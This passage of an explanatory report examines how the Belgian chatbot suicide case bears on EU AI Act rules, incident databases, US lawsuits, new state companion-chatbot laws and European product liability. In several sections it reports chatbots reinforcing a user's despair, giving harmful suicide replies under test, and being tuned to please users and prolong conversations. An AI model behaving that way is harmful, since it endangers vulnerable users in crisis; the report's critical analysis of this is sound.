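Parliament took a different approach in 2023 and proposed requiring the makers of "foundation models", the large general models on which others build, to identify and reduce risks before release. Dewitte objected that this would not cover companies that fine-tune such a model into a companion. The final Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, roughly one seven-hundredth of that threshold.

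That leaves Article 50, under which providers must design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI by the time they first use the system. This isn't required where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

Krook argues that this does little against harm that builds up over long conversations. A chatbot can reinforce someone's low mood over weeks or months through exchanges that each seem insignificant, and the person may form a close attachment while knowing that it is a machine. He adds that labels may even increase users' trust. Krook is mainly concerned with therapeutic chatbots, but Pierre's case supports his central point better than most, because Pierre knew that Eliza was a chatbot and would have learned nothing new from an Article 50 notice.

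Disclosure still protects people who might mistake a bot for a human, and a regulator can check for it far more easily than for manipulation. But a lack of disclosure was not the problem in Pierre's conversations.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments did not suspend the existing prohibitions, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, so points (a) and (b) still apply. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start the same day, but the amendments postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The delay makes little difference for companion chatbots, because Annex III never covered most of them.

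Lawmakers also added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that the widespread use of such systems made the change necessary. Lawmakers therefore recorded their reason for amending Article 5 in response to a scandal, but they left no such record for the Belgian case.

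The new bans would also have been a better model for a rule about chatbots and suicide. They cover systems made to produce the forbidden material, and systems where it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. No one has to prove a manipulative purpose or show how a victim reached a decision. Journalists obtained harmful replies about suicide by testing Chai's app in 2023, and this is the kind of evidence that would be needed under such a rule. Parliament and the Council did not extend this approach to conversations.

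Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act by investigating AI systems and acting against those that break the rules. By 17 June 2026 Belgium was one of six countries that had not designated one, while nine had completed their designations, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act. The Belgian government's coalition agreement points to the telecoms regulator, BIPT, as the likely main authority.

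Belgium has named 20 bodies to protect fundamental rights under the Act, but their powers concern high-risk systems, which would not normally include a companion app. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the new ban on sexual images (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

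The AI Office in Brussels could fill part of the gap. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expand the office's enforcement role. The Act already gave it powers over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, but it is unclear whether Chai's own models count as general-purpose. Otherwise, enforcement falls to the national authority, which also handles complaints about AI systems under the Act. Until Belgium has a functioning authority, a family in Claire's position would have to turn to the data protection authority and the economy ministry, as De Ketelaere and her colleagues did in 2023.

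## How the case has been used in later debates on companion chatbots

The Brussels Times brought the story to English-speaking readers under the headline "Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT". The paper corrected its article the next day, but the old headline still appears in *Incident 505* of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. The mistaken reference to ChatGPT probably came from La Libre's introduction, and it pointed readers to OpenAI, which had no part in building Chai's app.

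A more serious error in the database's description is the claim that Eliza encouraged Pierre to take his life "to improve the health of the planet". In La Libre's report, Pierre raised the idea of sacrifice, and no published line shows the chatbot proposing it. The description also reduces six weeks of daily exchanges to "a conversation" and dates the incident to 27 March 2023, although the date of death is not public. The editors did write "reportedly", and they list seven press reports.

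The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor, with summaries written by an AI system. Its entry, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice*, names GPT-J at the top but calls Eliza a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" a few lines later. It states that the death "directly resulted" from the interaction, and later that the AI system "indirectly led" to harm. It also mentions the man's depression, though no such diagnosis is public.

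Neither entry includes the crisis that took Pierre to a hospital emergency department about a year before his death. The Brussels Times also left it out, mentioning only "first signs of trouble" and anxiety about the climate. Without this detail, readers see a worried man whose life went wrong when he found a chatbot. Researchers and officials use these databases to count and compare incidents, so an omission there can spread further than one in a newspaper.

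### The argument over a pause

The case entered the wider debate on AI risk within days. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. One signatory, the cognitive scientist and prominent language model critic Gary Marcus, had predicted in late 2022 that the first death by chatbot might come in 2023. In early April he described Pierre's death as the first known to be "associated" with a chatbot, which was more careful wording than most headlines used.

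The case supported Marcus's own argument better than the letter's. He held that mediocre, unreliable AI was already dangerous once enough people used it, whether or not anyone built a superhuman system, and Chai's chatbot was a fair example. But it ran on a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, so a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would not have affected the app. The letter is also dated 22 March, six days before La Libre's report, so it was not a response to Pierre's death.

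### The American lawsuits

A better-documented case largely replaced the Belgian one in these debates in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a larger rival of Chai, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had formed a close attachment to one of the company's characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, sued OpenAI.

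| | Pierre | Sewell Setzer | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal action | Two complaints to Belgian regulators, no known lawsuit | Federal lawsuit in Florida | Lawsuit in California |
| Defendants | None | Character.AI, its two founders and Google | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Published conversations | A few lines and the final exchange, in a newspaper | Extracts and screenshots in the complaint | Long extracts in the complaint |
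| Court decision | None | Most claims allowed to proceed, May 2025 | No finding of liability by late October 2026 |

The longer extracts show more of what came before a given reply than the few lines in La Libre do. The families' lawyers chose the extracts, but a defendant that holds the full record can respond to them. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. Chai has never had to give such a response about Pierre.

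The May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case is the most important legal step so far. Character.AI had argued that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, but Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to accept this at that stage. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's complaints concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This allowed product liability claims, which hold a manufacturer responsible for defects, to proceed. Conway did not rule on what caused Sewell's death, because a judge deciding whether a case may proceed assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true.

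If the settlement holds, no jury will decide it either. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the agreement was "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen the case. In mid-February, Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, still wrote of settlements that "may soon arrive" and expected litigation to continue for a long time.

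Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating under court supervision, on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would shut the platform down without a suitable bid. The lawsuits only partly explain the filing, since the company also cited high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

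Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If it does, a family without a settlement would generally have to seek compensation from whatever money the bankruptcy leaves, not from the buyer.

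The number of cases against OpenAI has grown. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated actions, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

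The closest parallels to Pierre are adults, although the public debate has focused mostly on teenagers. Families who sued OpenAI in November 2025 included those of men aged 23, 26 and 48 who had died by suicide. None of these cases had led to a finding of liability by the time of Moen's review in late October 2026.

### How much weight the Belgian case bears

Soon after Garcia sued, the Australian legal scholar Henry Fraser wrote *Deaths linked to chatbots show we must urgently revisit what counts as 'high-risk' AI* for The Conversation. Australia was then deciding which AI systems should face mandatory "guardrails" such as testing, risk management and human oversight. Fraser wanted these to cover companion chatbots and the general-purpose models they are built on. He also wanted regulators to be able to take a harmful system off the market.

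The Belgian case takes up only a few lines of the article. Fraser called Pierre's death a "similar episode" to Sewell's and used it to show that Sewell's was not the first. That allowed him to write of "deaths" in the plural, but his argument does not depend on it. His main reasons were that many users are children, that companies have marketed some of these apps to lonely or mentally ill people, and that chatbots can produce manipulative replies. Pierre was not a child and, as far as anyone knows, was not a target of such marketing.

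Regulators cannot add companion chatbots to the EU's list of high-risk uses without new legislation, so Fraser was too optimistic in writing that they can regularly update the list. Australia, his own country, also moved slowly. In November 2026, after it had announced mandatory safety rules for AI, he warned that the rules might still leave people unprotected from known harms.

The case is more important to Krook's paper on manipulation and the AI Act, where it illustrates his argument about gradual harm. That argument depends only on the pattern La Libre found in the logs, not on his stronger statement that the chatbot encouraged the man to kill himself.

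SAICC's product-safety complaint relied on Pierre more heavily than either work did, because his was the death it presented to the Belgian authorities. But the newspapers' tests alone could have supported its claim that the app was unsafe. The case is therefore most useful as evidence that a foreseeable danger had a real victim, and of little use for proving that a chatbot caused a death.

Later European writers have often used American examples. In their January 2026 article on "conversational liability", Lagodinsky and his adviser Francesco Vogelezang argued that European law leaves families without a remedy. They based the argument on the case of Adam Raine and did not mention Pierre, whose family would have been the more obvious example.

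The same happened in Belgium's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Court of Cassation. *Science sans conscience n'est que ruine de l'âme* (Nolet de Brauwere, 2026), the address its first advocate general gave on 1 September to open the judicial year, lists thirteen dangers of AI for the justice system. He warned that developers instil in AI a desire to please its users, which can go as far as "inciting adolescents to suicide" (in translation). He gave no example, but "adolescents" fits the American cases and not Pierre's. He cited Lovens, the journalist who broke Pierre's story, but for an article about Belgian companies' dependence on foreign technology. His wording shows how readily the American deaths now come to mind, but since his subject was the courts, the omission of Pierre's case is no sign that Belgian lawyers have forgotten it.

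### New laws in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. A companion must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

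California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referrals to crisis services. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours, and take measures to protect them from sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

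Neither law mentions the Belgian case. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's SB 243, promoted it alongside Megan Garcia. A committee paper may cite Pierre in passing, but the public campaign for the law centred on American children.

Both laws nevertheless address the best-supported criticism of Eliza, that it did not refer a suicidal man to help. The suicide protocols they require protect adults as well as children, so they would cover someone like Pierre. No EU law explicitly requires such protocols for companion chatbots. The reminders that a chatbot is not human would have helped him no more than the EU's disclosure rule.

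The laws also do not address how Chai selected its replies. An early version of SB 243 would have barred operators from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but lawmakers removed that provision. A company can still train a reward model to favour longer conversations, as long as it has the required safeguards.

### Who could be liable in Europe

Pierre's family could in principle still sue Chai under ordinary Belgian liability law. They would have to prove that the company was at fault, that they suffered damage, and that the damage would not have occurred as it did without the fault. The time limit is ordinarily five years from when the family learned of the damage and who was responsible, so it would run out around early 2028. Claims under the EU's 1985 product liability rules have a three-year limit, which has probably passed.

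A family in a future case could use the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that come onto the market after that date, and may cover a later version of an existing app if the update changes it substantially. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless.

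The directive covers software but does not treat information as a product, so a company could argue that a chatbot's replies are information, like the text of an e-book. The family would do better to challenge the design of a system that rewards long conversations, agrees with the user's fears and has no response to a suicidal message. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in Garcia's case.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Some users of a companion chatbot will foreseeably be in crisis. Tests like those newspapers ran on Chai's app in 2023 could show a defect. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, the court must presume that it was defective, but the EU has few such rules for companion chatbots.

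A user could claim compensation for psychological harm only if it was medically recognised, so being upset would not be enough. National law decides whether relatives receive compensation for grief.

Causation remains the hardest part to prove, although the directive helps in two ways. If the family makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. This could matter a lot against a company such as Chai, which wrote in 2023 that it logged every conversation. The court must also presume a causal link if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. It can also presume a link if one is likely but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut either presumption. It would probably argue that causation is hard to prove in a case like Pierre's because nobody can know what a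 distressed person would otherwise have done, not because of technical complexity.

The company that makes the app would be the main defendant. It could not reduce its liability by blaming a user who had written the character, although a court might reduce that liability if the victim was also at fault. If the company is outside the EU, the family can also claim against any importer or authorised representative it has there. An app store would be liable only in narrower circumstances. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect a group like EleutherAI. A company that builds such a model into a commercial app is still responsible for the app.

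Lagodinsky and Vogelezang go too far when they write that no one is legally responsible for what chatbots say. They want the EU to revive the AI Liability Directive, at least for chatbots, and to impose a duty of care that accounts for a user's vulnerability. A clear duty would make it easier to show that a company was at fault.

The withdrawn directive would have done little to help a family prove causation in a case like Pierre's. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault had influenced what its AI system produced or failed to produce, but the family would still have had to prove that this output, or its absence, led to the death.
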